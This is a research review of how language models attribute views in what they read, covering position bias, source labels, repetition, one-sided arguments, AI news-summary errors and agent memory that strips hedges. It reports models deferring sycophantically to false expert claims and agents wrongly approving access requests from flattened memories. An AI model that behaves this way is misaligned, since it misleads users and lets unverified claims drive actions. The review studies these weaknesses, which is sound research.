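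Suppose the Mill Street essay began with its steelman, the argument that builders need to park at the door. A model that took the opening as the author's view would report that the author wants the street reopened. The same could happen with a philosophical essay or a court judgment that opens with the position it later rejects. This is an inference from how such texts are built, which Lee and colleagues did not test. They give no separate score for articles whose lead and overall stance disagree. Where the two usually agree, a model can score well by following the lead, even if it cannot recognise what an author endorses.

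### The middle of long texts

Position can also affect whether a model uses a passage at all. In 2023, Liu and colleagues placed relevant information at different points in long inputs and found that models were most accurate when it was near the beginning or end and less accurate when it was in the middle. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) describes this result, which is known as "lost in the middle".

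Later research found a less uniform pattern. According to the review in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favour the beginning and others the end, and the bias changes with the task and the length of the input. Training can reduce this bias. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) follows Hunyuan-A13B through further training on long texts. Early on, the model assigned low probabilities to correct answers when the relevant passage was 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). This weakness shrank considerably as training continued.

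Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of up to 128,000 tokens. The models averaged about 73% on questions whose answer was a word or phrase, and did worst when the answer was in the middle of the report. In another task, the models had to choose the sentence that had been removed from a report. Average accuracy was 21%, and most models did best when the gap was in the middle.

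Li and colleagues found that models tended to choose sentences that repeated nearby names and dates or contained words such as "however", and paid too little attention to the sentence's role in the argument. This habit works in the middle of the report, where sentences often state concrete facts about people and places named nearby, but sentences at the beginning and end often resemble one another. The higher score in the middle therefore doesn't mean that the models understood that part better.

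In one example, a report describes a working group's first session, held in April 2008. In the correct next sentence, the group adopts the report on Algeria, which moves the account forward. Models often chose a sentence that gives 14 April 2008 as the date of the review of Algeria, which repeats the year but adds little.

This weakness matters for endorsement because a word like "however" may introduce either the author's rebuttal or an objection that the author will answer in the next paragraph. When the models wrote missing paragraphs or summaries, they also sometimes stated that a policy was already in place when the report had only recommended it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify who is speaking by the style of a text more than by the role tags that mark its source.

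Position also affects which passages models cite. Wright, Mujahid and colleagues (2025), in *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization*, had six models answer questions about long documents and quote supporting passages. All six took too little from the middle, and GPT-4o-mini quoted heavily from the opening. The material used in the reference summaries was spread evenly through the documents in three of the four collections, but came more from the end in the fourth, a collection of legal documents. A model that favours the opening is therefore most likely to miss important material in the legal documents.

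Wright and colleagues also trained five of the models on generated documents. Training on documents with their sections in the usual order did little to reduce the bias. Shuffling the sections could reduce it, most clearly in two Llama models, but usually produced less accurate evidence.

### Whose article comes first

Order has small effects in ordinary summaries. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compares summaries with the beginning, middle and end of their sources. Average similarity was 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle, depending on the model and the collection. At most 7.6% of the summaries were at least 5% more similar to the beginning than to the middle.

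Ma tested whether the order of articles could tilt a summary towards one side of a dispute. He or she gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one against. The model received each set in all six possible orders and was asked to write a neutral overview that represented every side fairly. Its summaries were closest in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a similarity measure called BERTScore. Being second rather than third made no difference. The effect appeared for all three stances, so the model was not simply favouring one side.

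Two other measures, which checked for shared wording and for factual support, showed no significant effect. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) also reports that it made almost no difference whether a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article came first. Scores on ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, typically differed by less than 0.02. The two studies are compatible, because a summary can be slightly closer in meaning to the first article without sharing more of its words. Neither study measured whether the summaries attributed each view to the correct side.

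When a model has to choose between two documents, order can matter more. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, pairs of short texts that recommended different answers, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall". The model favoured the first text in all ten versions of the test, although a label such as "official guideline" had about four times the effect of order when the two competed. Moving a text from second place to first multiplied the odds of its answer by between 1.4 and 5.9, depending only on how the test was worded. The study covered one model and 13 pairs of words, so these figures mainly show that a test with a single wording can't establish how strong an order effect is.

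Text that comes first does not always influence a model more. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) uses questions that a model otherwise always answered correctly. A bare note giving a wrong answer led to an error rate of 21.7% when it came after the answer options and 10.9% when it came at the very start. An argument for the wrong answer caused the most errors when it came before the question.

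### Reordering arguments

The order of arguments can also change a model's verdict. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), language models acted as judges in 15 appeal cases that had divided the real judges. Each model read the facts and one argument for each party, then named the winner. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials.

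Some of these changes in verdict are ordinary inconsistency. When Gemini 3.1 Pro decided the cases without any arguments, it gave its most common verdict 92% of the time, so two runs on the same input could disagree up to about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). Reversing the order changed 11% of its verdicts, which is no clear sign of an order effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common verdict 97% of the time, so two runs would disagree at most 6% of the time, yet reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

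The models didn't share a preference for one position. In the published figures, two set-ups significantly favoured the first party, five significantly favoured the second, and the other 13 had no significant preference. Many verdicts therefore changed without a consistent bias towards the first or last argument, and correcting for such a bias would not fix them.

Order also gives models useful information about who is answering whom. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) shuffled the arguments in a debate but kept the links of attack and support between them. Llama 3 70B generally became worse at ranking the arguments by strength, which suggests that it had been using the original order to work out which arguments answered which. Changing the order can also improve answers. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises of reasoning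 problems made most of the models commit fewer fallacies of a kind common in people.

These experiments measure which answer or party wins, how well a model ranks arguments, or how closely a summary matches its sources, so none of them isolates endorsement. We found no test that moves an article's own conclusion and then asks the model what the author believes. Such a test could use two versions of the Mill Street essay, one opening with the author's conclusion and the other with the steelman. It would also need to control for wording, because a sentence such as "But she forgets that repairs shut the main road" makes sense only after Orr has spoken, and rewriting it would change one of the cues that mark it as a rebuttal.

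## What makes a model adopt a view it has only read?

A model can correctly report that Dana Orr thinks the closure killed trade on Mill Street and still adopt her view, becoming more likely to answer that closing a street to cars hurts its shops. Researchers have found that four features of a text can change models' answers: whether the text presents a claim as a report, who the source is, how often the claim appears, and whether all the arguments support the same side. Wording such as "someone said" weakens a claim's effect only a little, and repeating a claim can outweigh the better reputation of a source that contradicts it.

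### "Someone said that"

*Hearsay or Fact?* measured how much less a sentence influences a model when it is presented as hearsay. In each test item, the model reads a photo caption and estimates the probability that a statement about the scene is true. In separate conversations, the model also gets one extra sentence, which people wrote to make the statement either more likely (a strengthener) or less likely (a weakener). The prompt introduces this sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and is otherwise the same.

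The measure of influence is the average distance that the two extra sentences move the estimate in the intended directions:

*movement = ½ × [(P after strengthener − P before) + (P before − P after weakener)]*

If a model's estimate starts at 50%, rises to 70% with the strengthener and falls to 20% with the weakener, the movement is ½ × (20 + 30) = 25 points. The starting estimate cancels out, so only the other two affect the result.

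The study covers 15 configurations, meaning models with particular settings. When the prompt presented a sentence as something the model had learned, the model's estimate moved by 16.1 to 28.9 points, depending on the configuration. When the prompt presented it as something "someone said", the estimate moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 configurations. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no clear difference. In the 13, hearsay had about 63% to 89% of the influence of a learned fact. The table shows six configurations and how often a sentence moved the estimate the wrong way.

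| Model | Movement, "learned" | Movement, "someone said" | Wrong way, "learned" | Wrong way, "someone said" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 24.2 | 5.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 16.3% | 19.2% |

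Hearsay moved estimates the wrong way more often in all seven configurations where the study makes this comparison. One item describes two college football players in a game, and its weakener is that the players are all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its estimate from 80% to 0% when it had "learned" this, but raised it to 100% when "someone said" it. It makes sense to dismiss such an implausible report, but it's less clear why the report should make the original statement more likely.

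The study offers two explanations. People sometimes say "someone said" to hint at doubt, and models may have learned to read the phrase that way. Or the phrase may lead a model to reason about why somebody would say it, rather than about what they said. Another possibility is that hearsay simply has less influence, so random variation between runs more often pushes an estimate past its starting point. This variation matters most for the small models, whose answers to the same prompt differed by 8 to 10 points on average.

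These results don't show whether the models trusted hearsay too much. The dataset records which way each sentence should move the estimate but not how far, and the study includes no human answers to the same questions for comparison. It also used only one phrase for hearsay, with an anonymous speaker, so the results may not apply to newspaper reports, which usually name sources that readers can judge.

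### Who the source is

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory tables to find out which sources the models favour. For example, two tables described a woman called Sarah Kim and agreed on everything except her date of birth. The researchers first asked for the date without naming any source. They then attributed one table to, say, a civil registry and the other to a social media user, and asked again. If the probability of the registry's date rose from 50% to 65%, the registry had an advantage of 15 points. Because the people and sources were fictional, the models could not rely on remembered facts or on a real newspaper's reputation. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because many of the models favoured one position.

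Overall, the models ranked government bodies first and newspapers second, followed by individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 preferred a table with any source to one marked as having none. They also favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. A person's academic title, age or gender made little difference.

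A preference for the civil registry is easy to defend, since registries record dates of birth. An account's large following is a weaker reason to trust it about a date of birth. Most of the models also answered more firmly than the evidence allowed, usually choosing one of the two dates even when Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered".

In that experiment, the models had no knowledge of their own to check the sources against. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two newer Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, on exam questions that they had already answered correctly. The researchers then added a claim that a wrong option was right and varied its source. A claim from an expert or a reference work changed the models' answers far more often than the same claim from the user. The models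 also followed a source more often when told that it had been right more often in the past. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

Source labels can therefore override what a model learned in training, and they can also determine its answer when it learned nothing relevant. The models in both experiments had no way to check the labels, so a false claim to expertise in the same words would have had the same effect. Shapira and colleagues' sources were wrong every time in these tests.

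### Saying it twice

Repetition can cancel the advantage of a trusted source. Schuster and colleagues compared a government source with social media users in three tests that separate repetition from real agreement between sources. The table shows how much each test changed the models' preference, relative to a baseline of one table from a government source against one from a social media user.

| What supported the social media claim | Average change in preference | Did the models now prefer the claim? |
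|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points | Yes, all 13 |
| One table that named both users as its sources | 6.2 points | No |
| The same table twice, from the same user | 30.0 points | Yes, all 13 |

A second person's agreement can add evidence if neither person copied the other, but one person repeating a claim adds none. The models did roughly the opposite. A second copy from the same user changed their preference about five times as much as the name of a second user did. They may have overlooked the extra name, which was a short addition to a table's heading, but that can't explain the duplicate's large effect. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a source, so the source labels still had some influence.

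Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but only the largest Llama model returned to the preferences it had without repetition.

Further training worked better. The researchers trained Gemma 3 4B to answer prompts containing a duplicated table as the original model had answered them without the duplicate. They also kept an instruction to consider credibility. In comparisons between a government source and a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, although the training examples had included neither kind of source. But the model's preference for a government source over no source also fell, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

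These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, which had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. In this artificial setting, deleting the duplicate tables would also solve the problem. Duplicates are harder to identify in real documents, where the same claim may appear in different words and two similar passages may come from independent sources.

People are also more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested for it in four models that played social media users. Each model scrolled through five feeds of four posts, with one post repeated in every feed. It then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. Some runs asked how true the statements were, and others how important, interesting or positive they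 were. Repetition that raised only the truth ratings would indicate the illusory truth effect, while a rise in all the ratings would indicate a general response to familiarity.

Repetition affected the four models differently. Gemma 3 4B rated repeated statements higher specifically for truth, while Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on every quality. Llama 3.1 8B rated them slightly higher for truth but lower on other qualities. Repetition did not affect GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, but it made the model's other ratings of posts slightly less favourable. In 2023, Griffin and colleagues found an effect specific to truth in an older OpenAI model, but that result does not hold for models in general.

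Bouleimen and colleagues' findings are consistent with those of Schuster and colleagues. Rating a single statement is a different task from choosing between two incompatible ones, where even a small influence can decide the answer. Together, the studies suggest that repetition matters most when a model has little else to base its answer on.

This could cause trouble for authors who rebut a claim, because they usually have to restate it. An essay that quotes Orr, summarises her case and then answers it may mention her view more often than its author's own. But in both studies the repeated text was identical and nobody argued against it, so the studies don't show whether restating a claim to refute it also makes a model more likely to adopt it.

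### One side of an argument

Arguments, unlike bare repetition, give reasons. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) tested how far arguments shift models' positions on 107 disputed issues in American life, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. The arguments came from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website, which publishes cases for both sides. They asked each model to choose a side, using six neutral versions of each question and running each version 15 times. The prompt contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. They randomized the order of the arguments because position can also affect the answer.

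Five models answered questions on all the issues, and four more answered questions on the ten issues that most divided the first five. Their answers generally moved towards the side with more arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. The table shows how it responded to each set of arguments.

| Arguments in the prompt | Answers for removing statues | Answers against |
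|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Only for removal | 100% | 0% |
| Only against removal | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| Three for, one against | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Three against, one for | 40.6% | 59.4% |

A single opposing argument sometimes made a large difference. When Llama 3.1 405B saw only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, it judged the law negatively every time. When it also saw one argument in favour, it did so 6.7% of the time. For eight of the nine models, a single argument shifted answers by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

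Before seeing any arguments, the five models nearly always gave the same answer on 21 issues, and each model had issues on which even one-sided arguments did not change its answer. A few arguments had the opposite effect to the one intended. For example, Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 points more favourable to a ban on TikTok after reading only arguments against the ban.

Triedman and Shmatikov combine these changes into a score from 0 to 100 for what they call open-mindedness. On the ten most disputed issues, the models scored between 5.7 for Grok 3 mini and 10.6 for Grok 3. The scores look low only because 100 is an unrealistic maximum. To reach it, a model would have to abandon its original position completely after every set of arguments, including those supporting it. The scores are useful for comparing models but are a poor measure of how easily any one model changes its answer.

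In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote 30 questions on history, politics and religion, with three to seven one-sentence arguments for the same side of each. He tested them on Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, two Llama models and gpt-oss-120b. Some prompts listed the arguments in a paragraph, while others presented them as a conversation in which the model had already agreed with each one.

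When asked directly for a view, the models switched to the side the arguments supported in between 3% and 53% of their overall answers, depending on the model and the format. Most answers that had been negative or neutral stayed that way. The arguments never increased the number of answers for the opposite side. More arguments did not reliably work better than fewer.

To test whether models agreed merely because the prompt leaned one way, Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones written for a different question. The replacements were usually less effective than the originals. With Llama 3.3 70B, a paragraph of relevant arguments raised the share of questions answered "I agree" from 3% to 47%, while the replacements produced no increase. In a few settings, however, replacements from the same subject area worked just as well as the originals. Mistral 7B answered "I agree" equally often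 when the paragraph contained the wrong arguments. Cisneros-Velarde concludes that the content of the arguments explains most of the effect, but this conclusion fits the larger models better than the smallest ones.

### Was the model persuaded, or did it answer another question?

Claude Opus 4 behaved unusually in Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment. When the prompt contained no arguments, it declined to take a side on gun control 83.3% of the time. When the prompt contained arguments, even equal numbers for each side, it never declined on any issue. Balanced arguments give little reason to favour either side, so persuasion probably doesn't explain the change.

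The arguments may instead have changed the meaning of the question. On its own, "Which position is right?" is a request for the model's opinion. After a page of arguments, it could mean "Which position does this material support?", and a model that interpreted it this way would give the answer the arguments support without adopting that view. Triedman and Shmatikov's results can't rule this out, because the models answered right after reading the arguments.

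What a model does later is useful evidence of whether it has adopted a view. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), AI assistants tried to persuade one another with various techniques. GPT-5's stated views shifted by as much as 72.7% when the persuader supplied relevant facts, while Claude Sonnet 4's shifted much less. The models' behaviour also changed, but the choice of technique made little difference to how much. A persuader can therefore change a model's stated view a lot without changing its actions as much.

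Models might also agree with users to please them. In some tests, Shapira and colleagues told the models that the user would see the answer, and in others that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same influence either way. The researchers had checked that the models understood who would see the answer, so trying to please the user probably explains little of the effect on factual questions.

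### When updating is reasonable

Someone who reads a good argument should sometimes change their mind, and a model that never did so would be useless for research. Shapira and colleagues make this case for models, and argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. For example, a model that trusts a reliable reference book has acted sensibly even if the book turns out to be wrong on that point.

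Their results also show why making models harder to influence isn't a simple solution. In one comparison, the model had first answered half the questions wrongly, and for those the added claim gave the right answer. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestions 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 looks much better in a test of whether models give in to users, but it also rejected most of the good advice. Both models followed the credible source about 1.3 times as often as the user, so by this rough measure Opus 5 was more stubborn but no better at telling strong support from weak. Telling models not to defer to users also made them less responsive to reliable sources.

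This defence works better for some of the four features than for others. It is sensible to trust a civil registry over a stranger about a date of birth, and to give hearsay less weight than an established fact, though nobody knows how much less. The defence does not justify giving a claim more weight because the same user posted it twice.

One-sided arguments are the difficult case, because changing one's view after reading new reasons can be reasonable when an issue has no agreed answer. Triedman and Shmatikov decline to say whether models should be more or less open-minded, since many of their issues are of this kind. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about statues were nearly unanimous on either side, depending on which half of the debate it had read, even though it had probably seen versions of these well-known arguments in training. A careful reader given only one side's case would ask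 what the other side might say, and would be unlikely to end up almost certain. Models' answers on such questions may therefore depend heavily on who selected the documents.

### How to tell persuasion from misattribution

None of these experiments records both what a model concludes and whose view it says it has just read, so they can't distinguish between two possible causes of a change of view. A model that reads the Mill Street essay and then recommends reopening the street may have been persuaded by the steelman, even though it recognized that the author rejected it. Or it may have mistaken the steelman for the author's conclusion and deferred to the author. Labeling the steelman more clearly would help in the second case but might do nothing in the first.

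A test could separate the two with a pair of essays that are identical except for the final verdict and the sentence introducing one argument. That sentence would present the argument as the best case for the other side in one essay and as the author's own in the other. The argument would appear the same number of times in both. Researchers would ask what the author concludes and what the council should do, in separate conversations so that one answer can't influence the other. They would also ask what the council should do without showing either essay. The street should be fictional, as Sarah Kim was, so that the model has no earlier opinion of it.

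The answers to the version with the steelman would then have four possible combinations.

| | Model's own recommendation stays the same | Model's own recommendation moves towards reopening |
|---|---|---|
| It says the author wants the street closed to cars | The model kept the views apart | Persuasion |
| It says the author wants the street reopened | Misattribution without adoption | Misattribution, persuasion or both |

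Researchers could resolve the last combination by stating that the author rejects the argument and then repeating the question about the council. If the model went back to its original recommendation, the mistake about the author was probably responsible; otherwise, the argument itself was probably persuasive. Cisneros-Velarde's control would also help here, since an argument about an unrelated subject shouldn't persuade anyone to reopen a street.

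Even a perfect reader might lean further towards reopening after reading the essay that endorses the argument, because an informed author's endorsement is some evidence that a conclusion is right. Researchers would have to give both essays to people as well, to see how large a difference is normal.

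## What happens to attribution when a model summarises news or stores notes?

A model that reads the Mill Street essay can see Dana Orr's name next to her claim. But many readers see only a summary of the essay or, if they are AI agents, a note that a model wrote days earlier. If the summary or note leaves out "said Dana Orr", readers can't tell from it that the claim was hers and not the author's.

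In this invented example, a model takes notes on the essay and later shortens them to save space.

| | Orr's claim | The author's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | "The closure has killed trade here," said Dana Orr, who runs the hardware shop. | Trade on the rest of the street probably rose. |
| Note | Shop owner Dana Orr says the closure killed trade. | Trade elsewhere on the street probably rose. |
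| Stored memory | Closure killed trade on Mill Street. | Trade rose elsewhere on Mill Street. |

Both stored claims come from the essay, but an agent that reads them next month can't tell that the first is an opponent's complaint and the second is the author's guess. They also seem to conflict, and the agent no longer has the information to choose between them.

The shortening removed the words least useful for answering "What happened to trade?" Kwon (2026) points out in *FACTWASH* that developers tune memory systems for brevity, speed and accurate retrieval. Keeping "said Dana Orr" and "probably" helps with none of these. Kwon calls the result factwashing. A claim is hard to check or correct later without its source, and removing the hedge makes a guess look settled. Tests that look for invented content miss both problems because the claim does appear in the original.

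### Summarising what people said

Much of a news article is reported statements, so a summary can lose a lot of attribution. In *SUMREN*, Gangi Reddy, Elfardy and colleagues (2022) found that reported statements made up 45% of the content of 633 articles. They used these articles to build a test with 745 examples, each requiring a summary of what one person said about an event. The average summary draws on about five statements, which may be spread across several articles and may identify the speaker by surname, title or pronoun.

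The researchers had GPT-3 write the summaries in two ways. In the first, it read the whole articles and could pick out the speaker's statements itself. In the second, a smaller program extracted all the reported statements and grouped them by speaker, and GPT-3 read only the relevant group. Human raters scored how well the summaries matched what the speaker had said, from 1 to 3. Extracting the statements first raised the average score from 2.76 to 2.92.

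In one example, the reporter Jamie Yuccas describes a town preparing for a solar eclipse and quotes the mayor, who joked that going without a newspaper or a Starbucks coffee would be a first-world problem. One model that read the whole articles wrote that the mayor thought it would be a first-world problem if the eclipse did not occur. GPT-3, reading the same articles, wrongly credited Yuccas with saying that the eclipse was expected to be the most observed in history. Extracting statements before summarising them didn't prevent every mistake, as GPT-3 then wrote that Yuccas talked about Portland, which she never mentions in the extracted statements.

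Much of the difficulty was in identifying the speaker. The extraction program gave the speaker's exact name in only 19% of cases until the researchers added a component that links words like "she" to a name, which raised the figure to 70%. Current models may not need a separate extraction step, since GPT-3 is long obsolete. Even in 2022, a model with further training on the task did slightly better with whole articles than a similar model did with extracted statements, measured by overlap with human summaries.

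### How AI assistants attributed the news in 2025

Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that an average of 20% of respondents across nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well AI assistants handle news in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The broadcasters' journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages, marking each kind of problem as absent, minor or significant.

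| Kind of problem | Answers with a significant problem |
|---|---|
| Any | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Accuracy of direct quotations (only answers that had them) | 12% |
| Telling opinion from fact | 6% |

The sourcing figure includes answers with no links, links to pages that didn't exist and links to pages that didn't support the claim, so it does not measure how often assistants confused reported views with endorsed ones. An assistant could attribute an opinion to the right person and still fail because it gave no link. Gemini also raised the overall figure considerably. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 18%.

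The 6% figure is more relevant here because it covers both opinions presented as facts and opinions attributed to the wrong source. It ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters. The rate was probably higher among answers that relayed opinions, since some questions, such as how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup, involved little opinion that the assistants could confuse with fact.

Some answers left out the speaker. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, a claim it took from an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. It also presented the White House's explanation of its tariffs as fact, though several economists had rejected it. Other answers named the wrong speaker. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal to President Zelensky, even though the article it cited named the minister.

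A third kind of error was to attribute a speaker's view to the publisher that reported it. When asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among his critics, though SVT had only reported their criticism. It also credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with an economist's remark that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia. Both answers present a view the broadcaster reported as a conclusion it endorsed. Such errors may be harder to notice than a missing attribution, because the answer still names a source.

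The test's wording may have encouraged this kind of error. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, often using phrases such as "according to" with the broadcaster's name. The EBU and BBC suggest that it may have done this because it was asked to use that broadcaster's sources. If so, people who ask about the news without naming a broadcaster would see fewer such errors.

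The assistants seem to have been improving. In the BBC's own tests, significant problems in telling opinion from fact fell from 12% of 362 answers in December 2024 to 3% of 237 in mid-2025. The comparison is rough, because the first round used some paid versions of the assistants and probably included more fast-moving stories. The study left out Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, because they often didn't appear for questions about current news. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and no repeat appears to have been published by early December 2026.

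### Notes that an agent will read later

Someone who doubts a news summary can look for the original article, but an AI agent that relies on stored notes may not be able to check their source. Products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn conversations into short standalone facts, which an agent retrieves in later sessions.

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave both products casual remarks about a fictional colleague, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." Both products turned every tested remark into a flat statement, such as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". A third system, which stored each remark word for word, turned none of them into flat statements.

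The experiment shows that the two products dropped the speaker, but not that they dropped hedges. Kwon calls the remarks hedged, but the five listed in the paper contain no "probably" or "I heard". The scoring counted a memory as flat if it stated Alice's new role without a word such as "said" or a label such as "user:". The word-for-word system put "user:" in front of everything it stored, so none of its memories could count as flat.

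Two smaller tests that used real hedges suggest that memory products often, but not always, lose hedges and attributions. Zep, a memory product that stores facts as a network of dated links, never turned "probably an admin" into an unhedged fact in 12 attempts. But it did so with "rumor has it" in 11 of 12 attempts and with claims attributed to a person in all 12, though it also kept the original remark. In Kwon's *FACTWASH*, an automatic checker flagged 5 of the 8 memories that mem0 made from hedged hearsay. About one in four of the checker's flags is a false alarm, so the true number may be lower.

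*FACTWASH* reports that 55% of memories made from conversational hearsay were faulty, compared with 7% of those made from business email. Of the 29 faulty memories, 27 contained something the model had invented or inferred, so these figures don't measure how often memories lose their hedges.

A lost qualification can cause harm even if nobody lies. In another of Kwon's tests, a user mentions that Alice has become an admin. Alice later loses the role in a conversation that the memory product never receives. Both products kept the promotion as a fact in all four test conversations. An agent that relied on these memories then wrongly approved 69% of access requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated their memories and the agent wrongly approved no requests.

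A word-for-word record of the remark would have shown that the information came from a passing comment, which is a reason to check it, though the agent still would not have known about Alice's demotion. Mem0 recorded an approximate date, so Kwon's claim that the stored fact gives no trace of its age isn't quite right for that system. In one example, LangMem kept the words "last week", which become misleading once the week is over.

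### Confident wording and named sources

Shortening a remark can remove both its source and its hedge, so Kwon tested which of the two affected the agent more. Instead of using the memory products, Kwon put different versions of the same false claim about Alice, who was really a viewer, directly into the prompt. The table shows the proportion of requests that each model wrongly approved.

| Version of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
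|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, with "a user states" | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Hedged with "probably" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Hedged with "rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Marked as "never verified" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Hedging the confident claim greatly reduced wrong approvals in every model, while attributing it to a user made a clear difference only for Haiku. Adding "a user thinks" to an already hedged claim brought wrong approvals to zero in all five models.

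The figure of 0.81 depends only on the mix of requests that Kwon chose and does not measure trust, because the models approved every request that an admin would be entitled to make and refused the rest. This pattern also means that the models already accepted the bare claim completely, so a better source could not have made them accept it any more.

These results seem to conflict with those of Schuster and colleagues, whose models strongly preferred a government source to a social media user. But their models had to choose between two contradictory tables, while Kwon's agents had one claim and nothing to compare it with. When Kwon also gave three of the models a reliable staff directory, they made no wrong approvals. Source labels may matter most when a model can choose between sources.

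"Reportedly" was one of the least effective hedges, although linguists class it as leaving the author uncommitted. Four of the five models approved as many requests when Alice was "reportedly" an admin as when she simply was one. Claude Sonnet's written explanations mentioned that the information was unverified in 18 of the 19 approvals that Kwon examined. GPT-4o-mini's and Llama's never did, and GPT-4o-mini's reasoning treated "reportedly an admin" as if it meant "an admin". Only GPT-4o-mini and Llama seem to have missed the attribution, though a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, discounted hearsay much more, with an average rate of 0.05 across three phrasings.

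Hedges were less effective in a second task, in which the agent approved expenses against a budget figure that was too high. Attributing a confident claim to a source again made no difference, and adding "probably" substantially reduced wrong approvals only for Haiku. Kwon built all these scenarios by hand, and they don't show how often real agents act on notes that have lost their hedges.

### What makes a qualification survive

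Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether a note can protect its own qualifications. Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects from medicine to scheduling and gave each a source and a level of certainty. One version of each note put these details in brackets and the other put them in labelled fields. For Orr's claim, the two versions would look like this:

- Trade collapsed (per Dana Orr; unconfirmed)
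- Trade collapsed / SOURCE: Dana Orr / CERTAINTY: unconfirmed

A model then compressed each note, together with seven unrelated ones, into at most 25 words, or 12 in a harder test. Another run of the same model read only the compressed text and judged whether it stated the claim as fact, qualified it or left it out.

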